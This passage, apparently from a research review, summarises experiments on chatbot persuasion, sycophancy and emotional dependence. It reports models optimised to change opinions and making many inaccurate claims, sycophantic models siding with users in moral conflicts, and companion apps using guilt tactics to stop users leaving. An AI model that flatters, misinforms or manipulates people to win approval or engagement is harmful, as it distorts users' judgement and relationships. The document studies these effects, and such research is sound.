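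Chatbots can also change what people do without changing their opinions much. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a conversation with a chatbot made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The models and strategies that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters. A company that counted only signatures would therefore learn little about whether anyone had changed their mind.

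### Whether influence grows with capability

The 2025 experiments also offer the best evidence on what makes a model persuasive. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were 1.59 points more persuasive on average. The gain was 1.83 points among models that the researchers had adapted for conversation in the same way, but only 0.32 points (interval −1.18 to 1.85) among models that companies had finished training by their own methods.

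Differences in this later stage, called post-training, mattered more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be equally large, differed in persuasiveness by 3.5 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Hackenburg and colleagues then optimized models directly for persuasion. They trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each possible reply would change the person's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive on average. It raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to 9, matching the older version of GPT-4o. Commercial models, which their developers had already post-trained, gained only about 0.6 points.

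This is strong evidence for one link in Russell's chain, that a training procedure can learn from ordinary conversations which replies change people and then use those replies. But the researchers rewarded opinion change itself. A system trained on approval or return visits would learn the same thing only if people whose opinions had changed gave higher ratings or came back more often, and none of the persuasion experiments tested whether they do.

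Personalizing the model with a person's initial opinion and reasons, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, increased persuasion by only 0.43 points. Models without this information could still respond to what the person wrote, so the result shows only that supplying it in advance makes little difference.

The number of factual claims was a much better predictor of persuasion. Telling models to focus on facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than simply telling them to persuade. Across strategies, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Many of the claims were wrong. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, fact-checking software rated 62% of its claims accurate, down from 78%. The errors do not seem to have caused the persuasion, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive.

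Models can make so many claims partly because they write quickly. In the 2026 study, AI models beat 56 elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had helped choose the issues and prepared for about eight hours. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the models to about the debaters' length and speed, the models made 12 claims per conversation, down from about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

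Whether information makes a model more persuasive may depend on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le used the same fact-based instruction and found that it made Claude, Gemini and Grok slightly more persuasive but reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 percentage points to 12.7. Persuasiveness does not seem to have risen sharply between the two large studies. The earlier study, which ended in May 2025, estimated an effect of 15.9 points for the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions. The models that faced the debaters, in experiments that began in October 2025, moved opinion by 13.9 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies covered different issues and were only months apart.

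If information causes most of the change, then the change is probably in beliefs more than in preferences. Someone who learns that a policy costs less than they thought may start to support it while still wanting the same things from government. The experiments measured agreement with policies, which depends on both beliefs and preferences, and were not designed to separate the two.

Training a chatbot to give answers people enjoy could still make it more persuasive, even if it got no extra reward for changing their opinions. When the researchers slowed the models down and shortened their messages, participants' enjoyment fell by 6.4 points out of 100 and their sense of having learned something fell by 11.8. So people preferred the long, fact-filled replies that also changed more minds.

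### Advice that takes the user's side

In the persuasion experiments, the researchers decided which way to push people, whereas a sycophantic chatbot supports whatever the user already thinks, which also tends to earn approval. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested how such support affects people's judgement of their own conduct. They first collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases where the community had decided they had. On average, eleven leading models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases.

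The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dilemma adapted from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Supportive replies raised people's ratings of how right they were by 2.07 and 1.55 points on a seven-point scale in the reading experiments and by 1.03 points in the live conversations. They also reduced people's willingness to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship, by 1.34, 1.04 and 0.49 points respectively. Telling people that a human had written the reply did not significantly change these effects.

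These are changes in people's intentions and their beliefs about a particular conflict, and the researchers measured them immediately. The design also makes the changes look larger than the effect of an ordinary chatbot. In an earlier version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that they instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more contrite. They left out a neutral chatbot because people tended to read neutral replies as support, and they had no group that went without advice.

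*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found less effect when the comparison was a neutral chatbot. In the study, 1,099 people discussed conflict scenarios with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. After one conversation, people who used the sycophantic chatbot did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than people who used the neutral one. The study asked different questions from those Cheng and colleagues asked, so the two do not contradict each other. But it remains uncertain how much sycophancy changes people's view of a conflict when the alternative is not outright condemnation.

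In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) asked 1,500 participants to each make ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger or what to forecast for the stock market. Before each decision, participants said which way they were leaning. They then talked with an ordinary chatbot, talked with one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without any advice. The researchers measured polarization as the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions.

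The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it reduced polarization by 0.22 SD compared with no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think that even one-sided advice contained enough useful information to correct people, and accuracy did improve by 0.12 SD in tasks with a right answer. Of 249 researchers they surveyed, 82% had expected the chatbot to increase polarization. The more sycophantic version reduced polarization less, but even this version did not make people more polarized than deciding alone.

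The decisions, such as investments in a laboratory task, had little to do with people's self-image, unlike the question of whether a friend is right to be angry with them. This difference may explain part of the contrast with the experiments on personal conflicts. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between tasks that involved moral questions and those that did not.

### Several weeks with the same chatbot

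A single conversation gives people little time to develop a new taste or habit. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot, for three weeks. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters such as friendships, careers and sleep. The researchers chose topics where the user had taken or was considering a questionable action, so that uncritical support could do harm.

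Every week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their chatbot and from close friends and family. They still preferred people, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller (0.19 SD) on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. This is closer to a measure of preference than anything in the persuasion experiments because it concerns a choice between two sources of advice, but it may still reflect what people had learned about a particular chatbot. The difference appeared early and persisted, so most of it probably came from the chatbot's immediate appeal rather than from a taste that built up over the three weeks.

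Over the weeks, people using the sycophantic and neutral chatbots reported feeling increasingly understood, and the rise was steeper with the sycophantic one. The software kept no memory of earlier conversations and its instructions stayed the same, so it could not have been adapting to each user. The users may have changed, perhaps by becoming easier to satisfy or by learning to explain their problems better. Some people also dropped out, and if those people felt least understood, the average would rise without anyone changing. Ratings of helpfulness and mood did not rise, which suggests that overall approval might not have risen either.

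People with the sycophantic chatbot were also less satisfied with their social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 for the neutral group, though they did not spend less time with other people. In a separate experiment, one sycophantic conversation made people expect that a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort to understand them (0.18 SD). If human company comes to seem less rewarding, people may turn to the chatbot more, and the chatbot would then have caused a change that increases its own use. But the group without a chatbot answered only the first and last surveys, so the weekly comparison can't show whether the sycophantic chatbot lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

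In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) looked for emotional dependence, meaning that people feel they need the chatbot and are distressed without it. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

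A design choice alone, the expressive voice, raised average use by about 40%, from 4.35 to 6.16 minutes a day. Among people who spent the same amount of time with ChatGPT, those with the expressive voice scored 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of dependence than those who used text. This comparison excludes any dependence the voice caused by increasing use, so it does not measure the voice's total effect.

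Heavier users were lonelier and more dependent at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk, and people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked more. Average daily use hardly changed over the four weeks. That is some evidence against participants wanting the chatbot more over time, though the instruction to spend five minutes a day probably kept use steady. Every participant had a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened to them without one.

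*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a trial in which people spent three weeks either playing word games or talking with Replika, a popular app that offers an artificial friend or partner. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that, four weeks after a 21-day trial of this design with 183 people, a follow-up found the word games more habit-forming than the companion, even though companion apps might be expected to create strong attachment. A small trial of volunteers can miss the few people who become strongly attached. But without the word games as a comparison, any lasting use of the companion could have looked like a special kind of dependence.

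### Whether people want to come back

A growing wish to return is the closest match to Russell's claim, because companies measure return visits and sometimes optimize for them. Three of the studies included questions about this wish.

| Study | Comparison | What the researchers asked | Result | When they asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues, live conversations | Supportive or critical chatbot | How likely are you to use it again for similar questions? | 0.61 points higher out of 7, or 13% | Once, straight after the conversation |
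| Ibrahim and colleagues, three-week trial | Sycophantic or neutral chatbot | Would you ask the chatbot or people close to you? | Gap 0.37 points smaller out of 7 | Weekly for three weeks |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice experiment | Sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots | Which would you most want to keep talking to? | 54.6% of 500 people chose the sycophantic one | Once, after a short conversation with each |
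| Conlon and Schwardmann | Extra sycophantic or ordinary chatbot | Do you want the same chatbot for a later decision? | Slightly lower demand for the extra sycophantic one (p < 0.10) | After each decision |

None of these figures measures voluntary visits. An intention stated minutes after a pleasant conversation is weak evidence of dependence, although Cheng and colleagues describe their result as a sign of it. In the choice experiment, people talked with each chatbot for only three turns, so their choices mostly reflect preferences they already had. Those who picked the sycophantic chatbot tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

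The last row, which seems to contradict the others, has a different starting point. Ibrahim and colleagues made their neutral chatbot less flattering than an ordinary one by using a second pass of the software to remove affirming language. Conlon and Schwardmann made an ordinary chatbot more flattering, and people found it less useful and less enjoyable. Approval may therefore rise with sycophancy up to about the level of today's models and then level off or fall.

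Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found a similar pattern when they compared an ordinary model with an objective version and two sycophantic ones. In tests where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the ordinary one 59.6% and the most sycophantic one 8.7%. Yet the 200 people who discussed policy with these models rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. The sycophantic versions did not score significantly higher than the ordinary one. The study also found no detectable difference in how often people changed their opinions, but with about 50 people per version, it could have missed a moderate effect.

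Training on approval could produce this pattern without changing what any user wants, because a company that follows users' ratings will tend to end up near the amount of flattery users already like. The result also means that a company can gain only so much from flattery alone, unless people's taste for it grows.

Companies can also keep people talking without changing what they want. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes an audit of six companion apps, five of which responded to goodbyes with tactics such as guilt or hints that the user would miss something. These tactics increased engagement significantly. They rely on reactions people already have, such as reluctance to seem rude. A myopic learner could discover such tactics from what users do next.

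Ibrahim and colleagues' two designs could be combined to test whether a taste for flattery grows. Participants would use different chatbots for three weeks, then all try the same three unlabelled chatbots and choose which to keep. If more people chose the sycophantic chatbot after weeks of flattery than after weeks of neutral advice, their preferences would have shifted in a direction that rewards the system. With about 340 people in each group, as in the three-week trial, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 11 percentage points.
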